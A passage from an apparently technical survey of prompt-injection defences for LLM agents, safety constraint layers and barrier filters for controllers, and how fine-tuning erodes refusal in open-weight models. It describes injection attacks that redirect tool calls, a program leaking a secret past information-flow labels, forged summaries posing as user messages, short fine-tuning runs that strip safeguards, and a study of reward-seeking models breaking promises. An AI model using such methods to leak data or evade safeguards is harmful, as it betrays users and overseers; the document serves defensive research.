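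The separation can fail if the planner writes a program that lets untrusted text choose which tools to call. In one task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program that read the instructions and called whichever tool they named, and attacks then succeeded.

AgentDojo also favours designs that plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduced 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53% of them. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models tested, so its attack success rate of zero on these tasks does not show that it can do them securely.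 Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 55%, but attacks succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

### Flows that the labels miss

Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's labels can lose track of a secret. The following program, a version of an example from the 1970s, reveals whether a bank balance is above a threshold:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
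if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to False, and CaMeL labels `tmp` secret because the condition used the balance. The fourth line then does nothing, so CaMeL leaves the label on `rich` unchanged. `rich` is still True and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, `tmp` stays True, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. In both cases every check passes, and the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

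CaMeL can also leak data outside its interpreter, because it runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and the labels don't cover that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. A 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so a few dozen attempts could reveal all of it. An outsider can't simply insert a program that exploits this, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read untrusted text. But the labels are also supposed to limit the damage when the planner's program is faulty, and they don't prevent this leak.

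A complete guarantee would be noninterference, meaning that changing only the secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe. FIDES deliberately guarantees less, tracking secrets that the agent copies into a message but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues explain that full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from using any publicly visible tool after one that may have read a secret. An assistant that had opened a private calendar could never post in public afterward. The option of passing yes-or-no answers to the planner is another deliberate relaxation. Garby and colleagues accept that each choice is defensible, but object that a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell an intended exception from a leak.

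Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in it and checked the proof in Lean. A program can treat untrusted data as trusted only by using an `endorse` command, which a reviewer can search for. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without policy checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, the attacker had replaced the file, and the agent had endorsed its contents.

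All these systems also depend on correctly identifying the user's words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a common situation in which this fails. When a conversation gets too long, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex replace earlier parts with a summary written by a model. In all 1,108 automatic cases the researchers recorded, the summary appeared as a message from the user. They then tested a version of Progent that derives new permissions from each user message. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent and an attacker's notice gave a different one. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it. Fei and colleagues propose authenticating each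 user message on arrival and basing permissions only on those messages.

### What each design gives up

The table lists the main designs from the loosest connection between text and action to the tightest control over data.

| Design | Tasks it rules out | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Anything that requires the model to read a document | The results shown to the user |
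| The model fixes its plan before reading anything | Choosing the next step from what a document says | Details of the planned steps, such as the body of an email |
| A separate model reads each document and returns only yes or no | Using a document's wording in later steps | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| A planner directs a quarantined model | Letting the planner react to free text | The content of any variable, even an address the planner sends to |
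| Labels restrict the data as well | Paying or sending as an outside document directs | Text that the policy allows to be untrusted |

The loss depends heavily on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It did in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the Slack and banking tasks.

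An attacker who can't add an action can still corrupt the data in an action the user wants. Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of this kind. In one, an agent handles a complaint about a damaged item, and the order record allows a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim that company policy adds $175 for repairs. If the agent accepts the claim, it uses the right tool and refunds the right person, but the amount is wrong. Without a defence, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. Progent reduced the rate only to 15.4%, because the harmful call used a tool that the task needed. CaMeL reduced it to 1.3% by requiring amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. However, when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 13.3% of tasks, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agent.

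Sometimes the user wants the agent to rely on the outside document, for example when paying an invoice. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go on. Let p be the probability that it accepts a genuine record and q the probability that it accepts a forged one. Then

p − q ≤ d,

where d measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of record apart. If d is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine invoices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgery matches genuine invoices exactly, d is 0 and the system accepts both equally often. A better model can't overcome this limit, but information from outside the text can, such as a register of suppliers' account numbers. The agent could also ask the user to confirm each payment, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

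## Forcing a controller's outputs into a safe set

A controller for a motor or a power plant outputs numbers, and its designer can often write the permitted ones as equations and inequalities. Whether an agent should pay an invoice, by contrast, can depend on facts that no formula captures. A constraint layer turns whatever the controller's network produces into a permitted output. It comes after all the trained layers, so the final output is permitted whatever their weights are.

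### Limits on single outputs

For the controller that may push with at most 5 N, clipping is the simplest constraint layer. A bounded activation does the same job smoothly:

u = 5·tanh(v),

where v is the network's raw output and tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The difference shows in training. With clipping, raw outputs of 9 and 9.1 both give 5 N, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay where they are. With tanh, the slope is 5 at v = 0 and 0.05 at v = 3, which is small but not zero. In exchange, tanh never quite reaches 5 N, even when full force is the right answer.

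Neither function can enforce a rule that links several outputs, such as a limit on the total power two motors draw from one battery.

### Moving to the nearest permitted point

A projection layer handles linked outputs by returning the permitted point closest to the raw output v:

y = argmin ‖z − v‖² over all z in C(x),

where C(x) is the permitted set, which may depend on the network's input x. For a single linear limit a·z ≤ b, the answer is a formula:

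y = v − (max(0, a·v − b) / a·a)·a.

Suppose the battery can supply 6 kW and the network requests 5 kW for one motor and 3 kW for the other. Then a = (1, 1) and b = 6. The total request is 2 kW too high and a·a = 2, so the layer takes 1 kW off each motor and returns (4, 2).

When outputs must satisfy several limits, correcting for one can violate another. Suppose two generators must supply exactly 6 MW between them and the first can supply at most 3. Starting from (5, 3), restoring the total gives (4, 2), and capping the first generator then gives (3, 2), which is only 5 MW. If the two corrections are repeated, restoring the total gives (3.5, 2.5), then (3.25, 2.75). The first generator's excess over its cap halves each time, and the points approach (3, 3), the permitted point nearest to (5, 3).

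*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this alternation that, under mild conditions, converges to the nearest point of any convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). It gives each linked inequality an extra variable. For example, a limit on 2u₁ − u₂ becomes an equation s = 2u₁ − u₂ and a range for s. The program then alternates between solving all the equations with a formula and clipping the variables to their ranges.

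The point the method returns always satisfies the equalities exactly (up to rounding), but it satisfies the inequalities only approximately, because the method has to stop after a finite number of rounds. In the generator example, a program that stopped at (3.25, 2.75) would deliver the right total but overload the first generator by 0.25 MW.

### Training through the layer

To train a network with the layer in place, the algorithm has to know how y changes when v changes. It could trace the gradient back through every round of the iteration, but it would have to store them all. Implicit differentiation needs only the end point. Once the iteration has settled, another round changes nothing, so the final value s satisfies

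s = Φ(s, v),

where Φ stands for one round. Differentiating both sides with respect to v and rearranging gives

ds/dv = (∂Φ/∂v) / (1 − ∂Φ/∂s).

For example, if each round computes 0.5s + 0.3v, the iteration settles at s = 0.6v, and the formula gives 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. With many outputs, the division becomes a large system of linear equations, which Πnet solves approximately.

A designer could instead train an ordinary network and add the layer afterwards. Grontas and colleagues advise against this because it can make training unstable or the final answers worse. For example, if the objective is linear, a network trained without limits on its outputs can keep lowering it by making them ever larger.

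One test compared Πnet with penalty-based training on a small steering problem whose target lay outside the permitted region. Over 1,000 starting points, Πnet's objective value averaged 0.02% above the optimum, and it met every limit to within 0.001. The same network trained with a penalty broke the limits when the penalty was small and steered badly when it was large.

Πnet's speed advantage over a conventional solver depends on the size of the problem. With 1,000 variables, 1,000 limits and a non-convex cost, Πnet took 6 milliseconds and the conventional solver took 10 seconds. For a batch of 1,024 such problems, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and the conventional solver about three hours. On single convex problems with 100 variables, however, the conventional solver was faster, taking 2 milliseconds or less while Πnet took 5.5.

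### Nonlinear limits

Convex sets have the same drawback as convex costs. A convex set that allows passing an obstacle on either side must also allow hitting it. For this reason, Πnet's demonstration, which plans paths for a fleet of vehicles, does not account for collisions between them.

HardNet++, which Min and Azizan developed with two colleagues in 2026, accepts curved limits. At each round it replaces every limit with its tangent at the current point and takes a step towards satisfying the tangents. For one output x and one limit, the step is

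x ← x − J·r / (J² + ε),

where r is the size of the violation, J is the slope of the limit at x, and ε is a small positive damping term. Take the limit x² ≤ 1, a raw output of 2 and ε = 0.3. The violation is 3 and the slope is 4, so x moves to 1.264, then to 1.038 and 1.003. It gets as close to 1 as anyone likes but stays slightly above it. With several limits, damping also prevents a particular way of getting stuck. The undamped method moves only parallel to the boundaries of limits that already hold, and on curved sets that direction may never lead to the permitted region.

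The violation provably shrinks by at least a constant factor each round if the limits are smooth, the damping is large enough and, roughly, the slope isn't zero while a limit is violated. The last condition can fail in practice, for example at the exact centre of a round obstacle. For the limit x² + y² ≥ 1, the slopes in x and y are both zero at (0, 0), so the step is zero and the point never leaves the obstacle.

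The table gives results from 100 starting points for a simulated wheeled robot that plans ten steps ahead around an oval obstacle. DC3, a 2021 method, first solves the equations and then reduces any remaining constraint violations by gradient steps.

| Network | Average excess cost | Worst error in motion equations | Worst violation of command limits | Worst violation of obstacle limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
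| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| DC3 | 13.6% | 0 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Penalty only | 24.8% | 0.209 | 0.109 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ is clearly the best overall, but its largest error is in satisfying the motion equations. The commands would therefore take the robot somewhere other than the planned position, so it may hit an obstacle that the plan avoids. These results took 500 rounds of correction per plan, and the paper gives no run times.

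### Staying strictly inside

Projection onto a boundary has the same flaw as clipping. The battery layer turns (5, 3), (6, 4) and (7, 5) all into (4, 2), so the gradient along that line is zero. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, propose a replacement that is to projection roughly what tanh is to clipping. The designer picks an anchor point inside a convex set. The layer draws a line from the anchor to the raw output and cuts it off where it leaves the set. It then multiplies the endpoint's distance from the anchor by a factor below 1, which rises with the raw output's distance from the anchor.

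For a range of −5 to 5 with the anchor at 0, one permitted factor turns raw outputs of 10 and 20 into 4.96 and 4.99. Different raw outputs always give different results, so some gradient remains, although it becomes tiny far from the set. The layer also changes outputs that were already safe (3 becomes 2.73 here), so it is unsuitable for adding to a finished network.

For linear limits, finding where the line leaves the set takes one division per limit and no iteration. When dividing money among 11 assets with at most 25% in each, the layer took 0.76 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 milliseconds for ordinary projection. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to variability, was 0.70, compared with 0.44 for ordinary projection. When dispatching taxis to 150 zones, the layer served 84% of demand, while ordinary projection served 72%.

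Schneider and Kuhn attribute the gap to lost gradients, but their comparison leaves some doubt. RAYEN, an older method that cuts the line off at the boundary, also maps many raw outputs to the same point, yet it too served 84% of demand and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60. Πnet's near-optimal results also show that networks can train well through an ordinary projection. A designer who sees training stall with many outputs on the boundary has good reason to try the soft version, but not to assume that it will perform better.

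### Choices instead of quantities

Some controllers must follow logical rules when choosing among options, such as which way to turn at each junction. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) enforces such rules exactly. Before the network runs, a program works backwards through the choices and derives extra rules that exclude any option that would leave a later choice with no permitted option. At run time, a layer takes the choices in order and selects the highest-scoring option that the rules still permit. If a network scores left at 0.5, ahead at 0.3 and right at 0.2, and the rules exclude left, the layer selects ahead. Deriving the extra rules can require a very large amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of earlier choices that the rules tie to a later one.

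On maps of 30 by 30 squares, where the task was to find the path with the lowest total weight from corner to corner, all of CASPER's paths were valid, compared with 6.4% from the same kind of network without the layer. But only 12.1% of CASPER's paths were optimal. Konathala and colleagues also added the layer to an already trained network, and 11.5% of its paths were optimal, so training through the layer made little difference on this task.

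| Layer | Limits it handles | How exactly they hold | Time per output | Measured violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | Convex | Equalities exactly, inequalities within a tolerance | 6 ms with 1,000 variables | At most 0.001 in the steering test |
| HardNet++ | Smooth, including curved | Within a tolerance, if its conditions hold | Not reported | At most 0.058, against 0.209 with a penalty |
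| Soft-radial | Convex | Exactly, always inside the boundary | Under 1 ms with 11 or 150 outputs | Not reported |
| CASPER | Logical rules on choices | Exactly | Not reported | No invalid paths, against 93.6% without the layer |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they show only orders of magnitude.

### From one output to a whole trajectory

Limiting each command doesn't keep a machine safe over time. A car travelling at 30 m/s whose brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second needs 56 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from a wall, no braking command can prevent a crash. The limit has to take effect earlier, while a safe command still exists.

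A control barrier function h does this. It is a function of the system's state x that is zero or positive exactly where the state is safe. The controller may only use commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large and the condition allows a fast approach. At the boundary h is 0, so the condition forbids any further decrease. It implies that h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative if the system starts in a safe state.

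Many machines follow equations of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. A safety filter then takes the policy's proposed command and solves

minimize ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x).

This is a quadratic program because it minimizes a sum of squares under limits that are linear in u. It is also a projection, so the methods above apply, though here the permitted set changes with the state.

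Suppose a position x changes at the rate u and must stay at or above 1. With h = x − 1 and α = 1, the condition becomes u ≥ −(x − 1). If a policy proposes u = −2 at x = 1.5, the condition raises it to −0.5. If the policy keeps proposing −2, the position follows x = 1 + 0.5e^(−t), which comes within 0.07 of the limit after two seconds and never crosses it.

The proof makes no assumption about how the policy works, so the filter makes safety a property by construction of the whole control system. It does assume that f and g are right. Now add a drift of −0.6 that the designer left out, such as a leak or a steady wind, so that the position really changes at the rate u − 0.6. The policy still pushes down, the filter still returns −(x − 1), and

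dx/dt = −(x − 1) − 0.6 = 0.4 − x.

Although every command satisfies the filter's condition, the position crosses 1 after about 0.6 seconds and settles at 0.4, well outside the safe set.

If the designer knows that the drift can be at most 0.6, the rule u ≥ −(x − 1) + 0.6 restores the guarantee. But without drift, this rule eventually pushes the position up to at least 1.6, so the machine loses part of its working range. A steeper rule sacrifices less of that range but only reduces the error. With α = 10, the position settles at 0.94. Steep rules also need fast computers. A filter with α = 10 that updates every 0.2 seconds would accept −5 at position 1.5, and the position would fall to 0.5 by the next check.

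### Barrier layers at scale

A filter that corrects a finished policy can make it clumsy, so researchers also train policies with the filter in place. This takes a lot of computation, because training must solve the quadratic program at every time step of every simulated trajectory and pass gradients through all the solutions. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* that earlier work of this kind rarely went beyond 16 state variables. They trained a controller for 100 quadcopters flying around three obstacles, with 1,200 state variables and 400 commands.

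Their main shortcut drops the denominator of the implicit-differentiation formula. In the one-number example above, this gives a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.6, which has the right sign but the wrong size. They prove that, under certain conditions, following such gradients still lowers the training loss on average. With 100 quadcopters, training used about 2 GB of graphics memory, while tracing gradients through every round and standard implicit differentiation both exceeded the 16 GB available.

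Standard implicit differentiation gave a lower final cost than the shortcut on all four of the smaller tasks where it worked, although the shortcut gave a lower running cost on three of them. The shortcut is mainly useful, then, when the exact method doesn't fit. In simulation, the barrier values stayed above zero. This confirms that the software works, but training and the filter use the same equations of motion, so it is little evidence of how the filter would handle a drift that those equations omit. The theory also assumes that the limits on the commands never conflict, which is easier to satisfy when commands can be arbitrarily large than with real motors.

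### Inside the policy or part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, and the algorithm makes those that earned high rewards more likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to include a filter. The designer can make it the policy's last layer, so that gradients pass through it, or treat it as part of the environment. With the second option, if the policy proposes −2, the environment responds as if it had chosen −0.5, and the algorithm needs no changes.

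Both are affected by the flattening that projection causes. At position 1.5, proposals of −0.6, −2 and −50 all become −0.5 and receive the same reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. With the filter inside the policy, the gradient for such a proposal is exactly zero, or, if there are several commands, loses only the part perpendicular to the boundary. With the filter in the environment, the algorithm relies on a critic, a second network that estimates future rewards from the proposed action. The critic's estimate is only roughly flat where the true reward is flat, so the policy still receives some gradient, though an unreliable one.

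In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy. The usual remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. This penalty is 2.25 for a proposal of −2 but 0.01 for −0.6, so it draws proposals back towards the boundary. The designer subtracts it from the reward if the filter is in the environment, or adds it to the policy's loss if the filter is inside the policy. With suitable remedies, filters inside the policy matched or beat those in the environment on a range of tasks. Under mild assumptions, though, the best achievable reward is the same either way, so the environment is a sensible place to start: it works with any standard algorithm and doesn't need a differentiable filter.

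*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not reduce performance, though many researchers have assumed that any filter must. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe forever. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the highest reward available in the filtered environment is at least that of the best safe policy. It can't be higher, because the filter makes every policy safe.

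The theorem also requires that training starts inside that set, rewards are bounded, the environment and the filter don't change over time, and the same filter runs after deployment. It covers the end result of learning but not how long learning takes. In tests on a standard set of simulated robots, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of policies trained without a filter.

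The rule u ≥ −(x − 1) is not perfect in this sense. A machine that can stop instantly could safely move from 1.5 to 1.1 at its full rate of −2, which takes 0.2 seconds. Under the rule, the same move takes at least 1.6 seconds, however the controller is trained.

For a system with finitely many states, a program can compute the largest safe set. It marks the failure states, then marks every state in which all actions risk reaching a marked one, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose a sled is on a slope with cells numbered 0 to 5, where cell 0 is a cliff and cell 1 is so steep that the sled slides off whatever it does. The program marks 0 and then 1. It stops there because the sled can still hold its place in cell 2, so the only action to forbid is moving down from cell 2. Researchers call a filter that blocks such actions a shield. For a continuous system, a shield works on a simplified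 finite model, so its guarantee depends on how well that model represents the real system.

### Doing without a filter

Some controllers don't have time to solve an optimization program at every step. Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, instead put the barrier condition into the training loss and run the trained policy alone. If the policy satisfies the condition with some margin at one state, a Lipschitz bound guarantees that the condition also holds in a ball around that state. With a margin of 0.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, the ball's radius is 0.05. Finitely many such balls can cover the region of reachable safe states, so finitely many training trajectories could be enough to ensure the condition holds throughout it.

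Wu and Drgoňa describe the main theorem as an existence result, and the number of trajectories it requires could be enormous. A quadcopter's state has 12 numbers, and if each can vary over a range of 1, covering the region with balls of radius 0.05 takes more than a trillion balls. The proof also assumes that the balls around earlier trajectories stay fixed as more data arrive, but retraining changes the policy and therefore the margins. Unless someone checks that the balls cover the region for the final weights, the policy's safety is still a learned tendency.

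### How these methods fail and how it shows

**No permitted command exists.** Suppose the motor in the drift example can push upwards at a rate of at most 0.3. At position 1.2, the corrected rule requires at least 0.4, so the permitted set is empty. A strict solver reports an error, so the designer must decide beforehand what the machine does in that case. Many programs avoid the error by adding a slack variable, which lets the solver break the limit but adds a penalty for doing so. The controller keeps running, but the limit is no longer guaranteed, so the log should record every moment when the slack is above zero.

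**The model is wrong.** In the drift example, the filter's own records show no fault, but the predicted and measured rates of change differ by a steady −0.6 from the first moment, before the position has crossed the limit. A steady gap like this calls for a larger safety margin or a better model. Engineers can usually bound such errors for a motor, but whether anyone can do so for an AI system acting in the open world is a much wider dispute.

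**The state estimate is wrong.** If a sensor reads 0.2 too high, the filter holds the reading at 1 while the true position settles at 0.8. A steady offset doesn't affect measured rates of change, so the previous check misses it. A second, independent sensor can reveal it. If the error is known to be at most 0.2, the designer can require a reading of at least 1.2.

**The solver stops early.** A controller with a deadline may have to use an unfinished answer, such as the 3.25 MW output that overloads the generator. Measuring the remaining violation reveals this directly, as does getting a different output when rerunning the same input with more rounds. The solver needs enough rounds for the hardest inputs, not just the average one. Setting the output cap slightly below the real limit leaves room for small errors.

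**The policy depends on the filter.** A policy that is never penalized for unsafe proposals may keep making them. This can cause chattering, where the policy pushes towards the boundary, the filter pushes back, and the machine oscillates. The share of steps on which the filter intervenes, the average size of its corrections, and a simulation with the filter switched off all reveal the dependence before it causes trouble. When Konathala and colleagues trained a network with the CASPER layer and then removed it, only 9.4% of the network's paths on the large maps were valid, only slightly more than the 6.4% from a network trained without it.

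## How fine-tuning and reward optimization erode trained-in safety behaviour

Developers use examples and rewards to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, just as they train it to resist injected instructions. No constraint layer enforces refusal. It is a learned tendency stored in the model's weights, so any change to the weights can weaken it, even one unrelated to safety.

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list this as an accident risk for models whose weights anyone can download. An organization that adapts such a model to its own work may unintentionally weaken the safeguards.

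### How much refusal is lost

How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning varies greatly with the model, the data and the length of training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics. After each pass through the data, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts. The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. After five passes, only the smallest model, with a billion parameters, was more harmful on average than at the start. The two largest were about as harmful as before, and the fourth was less harmful. A developer who stops early to save money could therefore end up with a less safe model than one who trains for longer.

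Some of the measured harm came from harmless answers that were labelled unsafe. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often answered everything in that format, including the unsafe prompts. A single letter contains no dangerous instructions, but Llama Guard, the classifier used to judge the answers, labelled many such replies unsafe. This counted a loss of capability as a loss of safety. The opposite error is also possible, since a model that produces only gibberish would get a perfect safety score from a judge that treats gibberish as harmless.

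Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that safety scores after fine-tuning mean little without measures of task accuracy and coherence. They also found that the conclusion could depend on the benchmark and on whether the judge checked for harmful content or for compliance with the request.

### Why harmless data can affect refusal

Research since 2025 has found two faults in a simple geometric argument that harmless fine-tuning should be safe. The argument is that if refusal depends on 1,000 directions in a space of 7 billion weights, a random update has, on average, only one part in 7 million of its squared length along those directions, so it should barely affect refusal.

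The directions in a model's weights that are important to safety also matter for other tasks. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, measured how alignment training changed the weights of five open models and identified the main directions of that change. They then fine-tuned the aligned models and kept only the part of each update along those directions. Compared with an equally large part along random directions, this part improved accuracy more when the models were trained on mathematics data and did more harm when they were trained on harmful data.

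They also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less. This is a problem for any defence that relies on cutting out a separate "safety subspace", at least if the subspace is linear.

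The other fault is that fine-tuning doesn't move in a straight line. Let a be a direction that the new task uses and s a direction that refusal depends on, both 0 at the start, and suppose the task's loss is

loss = −a − c·a·s.

The slope in s is −c·a, which is 0 at the start, so the first step leaves refusal alone. But training raises a at a rate of about 1. After a short time t, a is about t, and training now pushes s upwards at a rate of about c·t. That gives s ≈ ½ct². If the damage to refusal is ½λs², it grows as

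damage ≈ ⅛λc²t⁴.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, even though a check of the first step would have found no movement towards s.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that the damage grows at least this fast in real networks under three conditions. Safety must be sensitive to a small set of directions, the first updates must barely move the weights along them, and the curvature of the task's loss must bend later updates towards them (in the example, this means c isn't zero). They call the degradation structurally inevitable, but that depends on the third condition, which a particular task may not meet. The result also covers only early training, so it can't explain why harmfulness fell again after two passes in the experiments above.

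The two explanations are compatible. Springer and colleagues' explanation requires directions that safety is sensitive to, but these can also matter for usefulness. If they do, that helps explain why fine-tuning on a mathematics task would bend towards them. Earlier work that they cite fits less well, because removing about 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety but left its general abilities intact. So some separation may exist at the level of individual weights even if no subspace is specific to safety.

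### Fine-tuning without losing refusal

To preserve refusal during fine-tuning, a developer can mix safety examples into the new data or restrict which weights can change. Kim, Won and colleagues compared several such restrictions on a safety-tuned model with 7 billion parameters in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026). They scored the model's harmfulness on direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusal).

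| What stays frozen during fine-tuning | Harmfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of the weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of the weights | 21.44 |
| 50% of the weights | 18.43 |
| 10% of the rotated coefficients | 14.67 |

The last row is the paper's own method. It first rotates each weight matrix into new coordinates, calculated from the model's internal values as it processes harmful prompts paired with refusals. This concentrates the safety-relevant information in fewer numbers. The method then freezes the 10% of rotated weights that matter most to the loss on safety examples and trains the rest.

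The training program keeps the frozen coefficients fixed, but refusal also depends on the other 90%, so it remains a learned tendency. Springer and colleagues' work also suggests that a set of directions chosen before training may miss where the updates later bend. The method works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it, so it protects against accidents but not attackers.

### Safeguards against deliberate tampering

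A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone can then fine-tune them in private. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much further training it withstands when someone is trying to remove it. TAR, a leading method, simulates such an attack at each step of safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

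These methods don't last long. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a multiple-choice biology benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. In four of five training settings, TAR withstood 66 to 126 fine-tuning steps before accuracy returned to above 60%. In the fifth and gentlest, accuracy had barely risen after 510 steps. RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, withstood 23 to 40 steps in the same four settings. An attacker needs hardly more resources than an ordinary user for fine-tuning runs this short.

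The same team asked whether a defender could make harmful training arbitrarily slow. Gradient descent has to take short steps where the loss curves sharply. If the curvature is L, a step longer than 2/L times the gradient overshoots the minimum by more than the original error, and training diverges. A defender who increases the curvature 100-fold without changing the model's outputs forces steps to be a hundredth as long. The team's method, SpecDef, increases the curvature in this way, and they prove that it slows ordinary training.

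They also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. Such methods can still help against accidental misuse, but a developer can't count on them to stop a skilled attacker.

### Removing the knowledge instead

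A safeguard might last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with most of the text about dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and dangerous applications) removed. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8–9% of the data. A milder version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

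The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards did. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. No defence the team tested, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

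A later result casts doubt on the resistance itself. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training. Two such versions of a model contain the same information, so if one recovers a dangerous ability after 1,000 training steps and the other after 10, a guarantee based only on information can't exceed 10 steps for either.

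In an extreme case, the guarantee gives practically no protection. Rosati and colleagues construct an example in which a model's last layer computes Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a list of useful features of the input x. Setting W to zero makes the output the same for every input, so it contains no information about the right answer. But the features remain, and in this example one training step is enough to recover the ability.

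They then tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models, with three runs of 293 updates for each. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the questions used for training, and the filtered model reached 58.5%. Rewriting the filtered model's weights before training, without changing its outputs, raised its accuracy to 69.3%. A similar rewriting of the unfiltered model made it slower to recover than the filtered one, although no knowledge had been removed from it.

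They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, but the evidence from these runs is too weak to support that. On questions that weren't used for training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the original unfiltered one 60.0%, a gap that could be noise. Those questions are a better test of whether the model has regained general knowledge of the subject, since it can memorize the answers to the others. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps of the original study. Filtering still keeps the released model from knowing much of the material, but the number of steps it withstood in one test doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a different attack.

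Some safeguards fail without any further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple, well-known attacks raised success rates against models protected by TAR or SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Rewards that favour the grader

Developers also change the weights, often with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at many tasks. If the grader always rewards what the developer wants, a model that cares about the developer's wishes behaves identically to one that only pursues high scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

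One experiment fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies were then given a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model breaks its promise much more often when it believes that the grader rewards finishing, its honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

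The models came from two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

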